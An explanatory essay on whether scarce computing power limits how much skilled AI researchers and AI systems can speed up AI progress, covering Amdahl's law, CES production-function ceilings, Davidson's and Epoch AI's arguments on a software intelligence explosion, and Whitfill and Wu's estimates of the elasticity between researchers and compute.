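# Does limited computing power keep skilled AI researchers from speeding up AI progress?

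## How AI research turns skill and computing power into progress

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. A few large companies do most of it, and AI systems now do a growing share, especially of the coding. Developers therefore test new models on research and engineering tasks. Some treat a high score as an early warning, because a system that can do AI research might speed up AI progress and bring other dangerous capabilities sooner. How seriously to take that warning depends on how much research relies on skill, since it also requires experiments that need chips.

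### From an idea to a released model

Hugging Face, a company that builds open AI models and tools, gives an unusually frank account of its work in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook covers SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 11 trillion tokens (fragments of text).

To test an idea, such as a new way for the model to use earlier parts of its input or a different mix of training text, a researcher writes the code and launches an ablation, a short training run that differs from a baseline run only in that respect. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens and took about a day and a half on eight chips. That is about 300 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), roughly a thousandth of the 276,480 used in the main run. If the change helps, it becomes part of the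 baseline, and the next idea has to improve on that. For more realistic tests, the team also trained the full-size model on 100 billion tokens. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, could not do this for every test, so they ran some on a model with 3 billion. A team commits to the final run only after such trials.

Small trials are better at ruling out ideas than at confirming them. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model needs a longer trial before it can be trusted. Even after its trials, the team had to restart its main run a trillion tokens in because of an unexpected problem with scaling. Ablations and debugging used a total of 161,280 GPU-hours, more than half as much as the main run.

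Hugging Face thinks even a cleverer team could not skip most of these experiments. For example, its team learned by trying that adding scientific papers to the training data does not reliably produce a stronger model and can make a small one worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text.

AI research uses four inputs: cognitive labour and three kinds of computing power. Cognitive labour is the thinking, coding and planning done by people or AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it into scientists' tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ideas deserve compute) and engineers' tasks (writing code, monitoring runs, fixing bugs). Experiment compute is used for trial runs. Training compute is used to train models that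 people will use or release. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. An AI system doing research therefore occupies chips, and where those chips could also run experiments, it competes for them with its own trial runs.

AI research mostly improves algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By the paper's figure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data together determine how capable the next model is, and that model helps with further research. The paper calls this the core feedback loop.

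### The inference, link by link

The worry about research skill runs through four claims:

1. An AI system scores high on tests of research tasks.
2. Researchers who use the system get more done.
3. The capabilities of new models therefore grow faster.
4. Dangerous capabilities in other fields, such as hacking or biological weapons, therefore arrive sooner.

A high score can mislead if the test covers only the easy part of the job. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from lowest to highest as engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two. They also point out that tests favour tasks with a precise specification and an easy way to check the answer, and much real research has neither.

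Even a skilled AI system may not make researchers much more productive. It may excel at work that was never holding anyone up, or people may spend the time they saved checking its output. Researchers can also work faster without producing proportionally more of value. Someone who makes five charts in the time of one has not made five times the progress. In a May 2026 survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked separately about speed and value. Measuring what a system can do alone is also not enough to determine how productive it makes researchers. According to The Decoder, METR's "expenditure horizon", a measure of when AI agents become more expensive than humans, gives very little information about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that speedup would take a controlled experiment on the same researchers with and without AI.

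Productive researchers, in turn, will not speed up capabilities if something else sets the pace. Compute is the obvious candidate.

The final step in the argument is that faster AI progress brings danger sooner. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This holds if progress is broad, but Cunningham and colleagues show that "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, can accelerate without "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed on this point. Some found it self-evident that a system able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected each new field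 to require its own costly data and its own trial and error.

### Why a fixed step limits the gain

If a project takes ten weeks, five spent coding and five waiting for experiments to finish, an assistant that makes coding ten times faster cuts it to five and a half weeks, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would leave the five weeks of waiting, so the project can never go more than twice as fast. In general, the maximum speedup is one divided by the share of the original time taken by the step that doesn't get faster. If waiting takes a fifth of the project, the project can go at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues use it as one of their models of how research automation might go.

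A researcher who is waiting on one project can start another. This raises total output when the first project is waiting on a run that takes five weeks and there are spare chips, but if the project is waiting in a queue for chips, starting more projects makes the queue longer.

Some evidence suggests that code output can grow beyond the limit that other research work would set in a simple model. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what that implies about researchers' total output. Suppose that work other than coding used to take half of their time and that nothing could replace it. Code output could then at most double, provided that nobody wrote code for its own sake. Since the reported increase was eightfold, either the other work was less fixed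 than that or much of the extra code was worth little. We can't tell which from the count of merged code.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another, in general, with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements. A bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth person kneading dough, because the oven limits the number of loaves. The five weeks of waiting are the extreme case, with a σ of zero. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes. A household that heats with both gas and electricity can use more electricity when gas is short. For AI research, the main question is whether cognitive labour and experiment compute behave like bakers and ovens or like gas and electricity, which the next section expresses as a formula.

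Researchers could substitute labour for compute by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models can forecast the final loss or reward of 682 training runs. The 271 runs with a recorded runtime lasted under 13 hours on average, so good forecasts of runs like these would mostly replace small experiments, not the large ones where a substitute for compute would matter most.

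### Measuring skill and measuring progress

A research skill score measures how well an AI system does AI research or engineering tasks in a test. The score is available before anyone has put the system to work, and other people can repeat the test. But the tester usually supplies the question and decides what counts as success, so the score does not measure how well the system chooses what to work on. It also does not show how the system would perform in a company where hundreds of projects compete for the same chips.

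For progress itself, the most common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Single benchmarks last only one to three years, by Epoch AI's account, before the best models get nearly everything right. The index gets round this by stitching 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI explains. Many models have taken more than one benchmark, and those overlaps show which benchmarks are harder. A model earns a higher ECI by doing well on the hard ones. The method comes from the statistics of school testing. In its usual form, a model of ability θ facing a question of difficulty b has the following chance of answering correctly, where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

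$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, an entry in an online digest of Anthropic's documentation, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests link the internal and public data, so AECI values can't be compared with public ECI values.

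Acceleration on either index is the present growth rate divided by an earlier one. Comparing the two rates requires a scale on which a point always represents the same amount of capability, and no such scale exists. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ in this respect. A doubling of the growth rate could in principle arise partly because a point near the top of the scale represents less capability than a point lower down.

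Evidence of a speed-up also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of one in three of four measures, including the ECI. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, an index of coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such evidence, although it had little data from before the change. In the best fit, the trend for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was two to three times as steep as the trend for earlier models. A speed-up can therefore come from a new way of training models, whether or not AI did any of the research. Higher spending can also cause a temporary speed-up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that the strong results of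 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model came from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute.

Finally, public scores leave out models that a company has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a steady trend with one jump, but that its unreleased models rule out that reading.

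### What could explain a gap

At Anthropic, METR found roughly this pattern, in which skill and productivity appear to rise far more than the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, put growth in AECI since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

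A fixed step would explain this gap. If 48% of the work could not go any faster and the rest went 12 times faster, the whole would go 1.9 times faster. But the result would also be 1.9 if there were no fixed step and the true productivity gain were 1.9. The two figures also cover different periods, since staff were rating the newest model while the growth rate is an average over a year. So a gap alone does not show that compute is the cause, and there are at least four explanations to distinguish.

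Scarce compute is the first explanation to consider for why skilled researchers might not speed up AI progress, because companies already use a large share of their chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues warn that experiment compute becomes a bottleneck if it and AI capabilities are strong complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. If scarce compute is the explanation, adding chips should speed up research more than adding researchers does, and we should find researchers waiting for machines.

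A lab with poor research judgement will feel short of chips because it wastes computing power on experiments that were not worth running. AI systems may write excellent code for such experiments, and then people's sense of what to try next limits progress. Hugging Face remarks that a perfect ablation on an irrelevant question wastes as much compute as a sloppy one on an important question. Poor judgement is at least part of the problem if choosing better experiments gets more progress out of the same chips.

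AI research may instead be short of data. Hugging Face ranks choosing the training data as by far the most influential part of training a language model. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. AI systems can also produce some of the missing training material. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models. This should work best where a computer can check the answers, so a data shortage would show up as faster progress in code and mathematics than elsewhere.

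Or the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the skill or productivity figures are too high. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review also mentioned METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

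## A model in which extra researchers soon stop helping

Economists have a standard formula for what happens to output when one input grows and another stays fixed. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, applied it to AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson doubts that scarce compute rules this out, but he considers it the best objection and states it precisely before answering it.

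The objection is that testing ideas takes chips. Once a company has enough AI researchers to make every experiment as good as it can be, adding more helps little. The easy discoveries also come first, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress eventually slows.

### How the formula produces a ceiling

The formula combines cognitive labour L and experiment compute C into a pace of software progress, Y:

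$$Y = \left(aL^{\rho} + (1-a)C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more compute, including algorithms and data. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

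Let L and C both equal 1 today, which makes Y equal 1 as well. Now hold C fixed and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is the same as 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The labour term drops out, which leaves a maximum pace:

$$Y_{\max} = (1-a)^{1/\rho}\,C$$

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, AI progress can be at most 2⁵, or 32, times as fast as today (Davidson says about 30), no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever or fast they are. Adding chips raises this limit, because it is proportional to C.

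The table gives the pace of software progress relative to today, with equal weights and no additional compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |

At the start, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to the pace in every row. After a hundredfold increase in labour, another 1% still adds 0.5% if ρ is 0, but 0.28% if ρ is −0.2 and only 0.01% if ρ is −1.

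Davidson uses equal weights throughout and calls the choice less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to the weights. Ho and Whitfill guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute makes up 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending. If markets are competitive, an input's share of spending should match its weight in production. Giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

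### Epoch's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, argued against a runaway acceleration driven by software in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Its argument was that researchers' effort and experiments are complements. Its earlier work had suggested that such an acceleration was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but it now called that condition "most likely incorrect". If research also needs experiments, the acceleration lasts only until the company has to get more chips. AI could speed up the supply of chips too, but only once it was used throughout the chip supply chain.

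Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, complementarity that strong would end runaway software progress before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. In his reconstruction, an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a maximum pace of about six times today's. This limits how fast algorithms can improve, but not how much they can improve in total. If algorithmic efficiency now rises 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold improvement takes two and a half years, and at six times the pace it would take five months. Epoch's conclusion also depends on ideas getting harder to find. Each improvement then takes more research than the last, while each additional AI researcher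 contributes less, so progress can stop accelerating well below the maximum pace.

Epoch also noted that, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though Epoch conceded that it doesn't show how strongly they complement researchers. Epoch also pointed out that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment have not led to explosive scientific progress. That evidence concerns how research tasks depend on each other and bears only indirectly on experiments. Epoch called all of this evidence low in quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more, but it thought runaway progress should be considered unlikely until there was better data.

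### Whether the borrowed number applies

Davidson gives several reasons not to trust ρ values from other industries. They are hard to measure even in those industries, and the estimates he had heard of ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum pace anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These points make −0.4 a poor guess for AI research, but the unreliability of the estimates does not show that the true value is closer to zero.

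His argument about time does support this. Most studies look at what happens within a year or so of a change in the workforce. Over longer periods, economies behave more as if ρ were 0, which Davidson explains with a hypothesis from the economist Chad Jones. A firm that suddenly has too many workers for its machines can't use them well at first, but eventually finds production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. This step is weak because finding a new way to do AI research is itself research. If the new methods have to be tested in experiments, finding them requires the same scarce chips.

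Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, to show that labour can in principle replace compute entirely. Unlimited AI researchers could run an experiment without a computer by working out a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He admits this is infeasible. It also isn't really substitution, because AI researchers run on chips, which could do the sums far more efficiently directly.

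A better objection is that nobody has tested the formula over the range an intelligence explosion would cover. Studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Economists like the formula because its mathematics is convenient. The formula also implies a second limit, on the gains from compute, that seems hard to believe. Because it treats the two inputs alike, a ρ of −0.4 with equal weights means that unlimited compute could never make today's researchers more than about six times as fast. Anyone who rejects that limit has a reason to doubt the corresponding limit on the gains from labour.

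But Ho and Whitfill raise the same objection to the growth model that researchers use to argue for an explosion. Its designers built it for economies where inputs grow by a few percent a year. It has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost instant, infinite progress. Outside the observed range, the true ceiling could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

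A direct measurement would be more useful than any of these arguments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) later attempted one using data from AI companies, but it did not end the debate. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still said only that experiment compute "could be a strong complement to research labor".

### Getting more out of the same chips

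The replies that matter most accept that the stock of chips is fixed and deny that this fixes the number of useful experiments.

Economic estimates of ρ measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would make AI progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. These are guesses about companies that have never existed, and they don't explain how talent would produce the gain. If brilliant researchers only count as a larger L, the ceiling stays the same. They raise it only if they learn more from each hour of chip time.

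There are plausible ways to do that. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that abundant AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, pick more promising ideas and stop each run as soon as the result is clear. In the formula, this works like extra compute. If half of all chip time now goes to runs that better judgement would have avoided, cutting them doubles C and raises a ceiling from 32 to 64, but a company can eliminate that waste only once.

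Smaller experiments could save much more compute. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If most ideas were that predictable, compute would hardly be scarce. Hugging Face's small trials were less encouraging because they could reject an idea more reliably than confirm one.

Davidson's other main reply is that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. An intelligence explosion would then increase both inputs, and the ceiling would rise as software improved.

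A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, so old levels of capability don't matter. Suppose each useful experiment takes 1% of a company's compute. The company can then run a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms are, because it uses efficiency gains to make both the main model and the test models more capable.

Davidson gives two answers to this. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Second, over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near the frontier. He argues that if those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

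The historical answer is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers also grew, which could have made up for scarcer experiments, and because a world total does not show how many large experiments the few leading companies could run. Eth and Davidson acknowledge in a footnote that researchers may learn little from experiments with a GPT-3-sized model once frontier models are far larger. The dispute therefore depends on whether the smallest informative experiment grows along with the largest model. If it does, better algorithms won't remove the bottleneck.

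Davidson also argues that a company needs only one route that avoids large experiments, such as writing better software around an existing model or having the model generate its own training data. Different routes would have different values of ρ, and the company would use the best one. But the gains from such a route can run out. Forethought later conceded that improvements of this kind may face strong diminishing returns unless someone trains a better underlying model.

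### How likely Davidson thinks an explosion is

After setting aside the borrowed estimates, Davidson chooses a range for ρ mainly by judging what maximum pace of AI progress is believable. He considers a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own list of what unlimited AI labour could do. The range therefore rests on an informed intuition about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. The conversion to ρ also depends on giving compute and labour equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a maximum of at least 30 times today's pace requires a ρ no lower than about −0.12.

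He puts the probability at 10% to 40% that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so all the growth would have to come from software. He calls the numbers very tentative and isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch. A month earlier, Eth and Davidson had given 30% to 60%, but for a less demanding scenario, in which progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware after AI takes over AI research.

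### What a ceiling allows before it binds

Most practical questions about AI research skill concern much smaller changes. A developer deciding how soon to expect a dangerous capability wants to know whether the pace of progress might double or triple, and ρ matters little for changes of that size. With equal weights, doubling the pace of software progress takes 4 times the labour if ρ is 0, about 4.5 times if it is −0.2 and about 5.2 times if it is −0.4. A doubling is impossible only if ρ is −1 or lower.

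The value of ρ matters more for larger speed-ups. Reaching ten times the pace takes 100 times the labour if ρ is 0 and about 800 times if it is −0.2, while at −0.4 no amount of labour is enough. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives 32 times the pace if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if it is −0.2, so Davidson is too generous in saying that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

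For small speed-ups, the weights matter more than ρ. If compute has a weight of two thirds, doubling the pace takes 8 times the labour even with ρ at 0, and about 12 times with ρ at −0.2. So extra labour could help a company disappointingly little even when it is far from a ceiling.

### A simulation with no new chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what might happen after AI takes over all AI research. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast as a human. The compute for research then stays constant. Better software supplies more AI labour, which improves the software further.

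Forethought estimates that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The evidence is mostly opinion. Five researchers asked how many times faster total AI progress would be gave answers from 2 to 20, averaging 5, which Forethought converts to 10 for software alone. A simple economic calculation gives 15. It assumes that extra researchers add less than proportionally, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and it sets σ to 1, which removes any ceiling. With ρ = −0.2, the same calculation gives about 7.5, close to Forethought's median, so a ceiling of 32 would still leave room for a large initial jump.

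What follows the jump depends much more on σ. In the simulation, whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on

$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

where α is the weight on labour, λ discounts for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The median values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.25, so r is 1.2. Each time software doubles, the additional AI labour multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, and harder ideas divide it by 2^0.25. The net gain is about 3.5% per doubling, and it shrinks as software approaches its physical limits.

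That is a narrow margin, because with ρ at −0.2, one percent more labour would add only about a quarter of a percent to research output after the initial jump, compared with half a percent in the simulation. The multiplier would fall to about 2^0.15, and progress would begin to slow immediately. Davidson had written four months earlier that a ρ of 0 was probably a bit too high, and Forethought flags the choice as an important assumption. Ho and Whitfill get a similar result without any ceiling. Giving compute a weight of two thirds cuts their estimates of r to a third of their original values, which puts all of them below 1. They conclude that the question can't be answered with existing data and propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers.

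Forethought ran the simulation many times with different values and found a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These estimates also depend on the assumption that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute. If compute stays constant, three years of ordinary AI progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, and doubling the pace of software progress only makes up for the lack of additional compute. If software had supplied only a third of past progress, three years would require nine years' worth. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

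In practice companies keep buying chips, so the half of AI progress that comes from compute continues at its old pace. If the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported to METR really meant twelve times the cognitive labour, then with equal weights software progress would go 3.5 times as fast if ρ is 0, 3.0 times if it is −0.2 and 2.6 times if it is −0.4. AI progress as a whole would go 2.2, 2.0 or 1.8 times as fast. Even if growth in AECI measured that progress perfectly, METR's figure of 1.9 would be about as consistent with software progress having no ceiling (ρ = 0) as with a ceiling below six times today's pace (ρ = −0.4).

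## An estimate from four AI companies

Epoch AI used a σ estimated for American factories because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, was the first attempt at one. It uses data on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its estimates, compute and researchers are strong substitutes if research needs computing power of any kind, but strong complements if research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models.

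### How spending reveals σ

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how these companies responded to prices, because nobody outside the companies can see how much progress each mix of staff and chips produced. Suppose the price of computation halves relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 1, a company buys twice as much computation per researcher, so it divides its budget as before. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much and spends a larger share of its budget on computation. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much and spends a larger share on staff, because extra computation is of little use without more people.

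This works only if companies choose the cheapest mix that achieves a given amount of research. Under that assumption, the formula from the previous section leads to a regression equation:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)$$

K is experiment compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and γ is the weight on compute. The first term on the right is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line. It gives the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu let each company have its own constant, which removes lasting differences between companies from the estimate. They also assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, although they call 2024 borderline.

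### Where the numbers came from

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from operations and product staff. For wages, Whitfill and Wu divided total staff costs by headcount for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, the years for which they had financial statements. For the rest, about half the sample, they relied on job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of computation is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how much computation those chips deliver.

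Experiment compute is the least reliable input to the estimate. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's models in Epoch AI's database and took a third of the total as experiment compute. The one-third figure comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

The sample has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 of them are from DeepMind. But the periods the paper lists for the four companies add up to only 25 years.

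### One change of definition reverses the answer

The equation above treats a unit of computation as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu worried that larger models need larger experiments, so they also tried counting compute in experiments the size of the company's main training run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{tra}}}$$

Here K_res is experiment compute, K_tra is training compute, and x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. A fixed x doesn't affect the estimate of σ. This version adds training compute to the regression as a second explanatory variable.

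The table gives the estimates of σ from Whitfill and Wu, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
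| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. The paper also reports larger standard errors from simulations, 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier-sized experiments. With a standard error of 0.42, the −0.10 estimate is compatible with values up to about 0.7, the figure Epoch AI took from manufacturing.

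The same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, a company's largest training run becomes four times as big, and its staff and wages stay the same. The company doubles its spending on experiments, so it gets four times as much compute. The price of raw compute has halved and the quantity per researcher has quadrupled, which makes σ 2. But an experiment the size of the largest run now costs twice as much, so the doubled spending buys the same number of them as before. Measured in those experiments, the price has doubled and the quantity per researcher hasn't changed, which makes σ zero.

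At all four companies, wages fell as a share of research spending, while computation became much cheaper relative to staff and frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Whether limited computing power holds researchers back depends on whether they need computation in general or frontier-sized experiments in particular.

Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The data for raw compute are better. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, and it changes σ completely. When they posted the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, they said they would pick frontier-sized experiments if they had to choose, but conceded that this reasoning is far from conclusive, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

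### Why σ is probably not zero even for large experiments

The figure near zero is hard to reconcile with the data behind it. If σ is zero, a company keeps researchers and frontier-sized experiments in a fixed proportion. Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of such experiments never changes in their data, and headcount should not have grown either. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper for headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic that grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024.

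The regression could still produce a value near zero because it doesn't fix the effect of training compute at 1 − σ, as the theory requires. Training compute can therefore account for the growth in headcount, which leaves little for prices to explain. The paper's tables don't report the effect of training compute.

With the requirement, σ should be between 0 and 1. It would be above 0 because companies hired more people as large experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and below 1 because the wage share fell anyway. Researchers and large experiments are still complements in this version, but it gives no good reason to think extra researchers are useless.

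Even this estimate depends on the assumed third. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot over the years, because they in effect treated one of the two inputs as constant.

### What else the companies may have been responding to

The method treats every change in the spending mix as a response to prices. A commenter on the Forum doubted that AI companies minimise costs this way, and guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from twice the researchers but only 1.18 times from twice the chips. If so, a cost-minimising company would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter put the actual ratio at about 0.28. Whitfill replied that the best data he had were for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That makes the ratio 0.7, which is closer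 to 2.5 but still less than a third of it.

The guesses may be wrong, and there are also good reasons why spending might not follow the listed prices. Some of Anthropic's compute came through its partnership with Amazon, perhaps not at market prices. Companies pay staff largely in shares, whose value has risen enormously. New employees need managers and training, which limits how quickly a company can hire, whatever the wage. A company may also buy chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research later. Whitfill accepted that the costs of fast hiring and bulk discounts on chips would bias the estimate. A chip shortage would too, because a company's mix of staff and chips would then depend on how many chips it could get at the listed price.

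The compute figures are also far too low. Another commenter calculated that the method gives OpenAI about $30 million of experiment compute, when the company spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill showed that this doesn't affect the result if the true amount is always the same multiple of the estimate, because the constant absorbs the multiple. But the error would distort the result if the multiple changed along with relative prices, which seems likely. Computation became cheaper relative to wages over the whole period, so any error that also grew over time would look like a response to prices.

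The boundary between training and experiments is also uncertain. The same commenter noted that the $3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on training in 2024 would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of it may have gone to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as the final training runs. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much as the final runs.

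Technology can also change wages and compute use together. If better tools let each researcher make good use of more chips, researchers become more valuable, so their wages rise and each of them uses more compute. The regression would count this as substitution even if the higher wages didn't cause the extra compute use. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid the problem by using only the part of the price changes that local wages for skilled workers predict (the last row of the table), and their estimates hardly changed. But this check assumes that local wages affect research only through what AI companies have to pay, and local wages may themselves reflect the AI boom. Local wages also predict relative prices less well when the regression includes training compute. The usual test of their strength then gives 9.9, just under the conventional minimum of 10, compared with 125 for raw compute.

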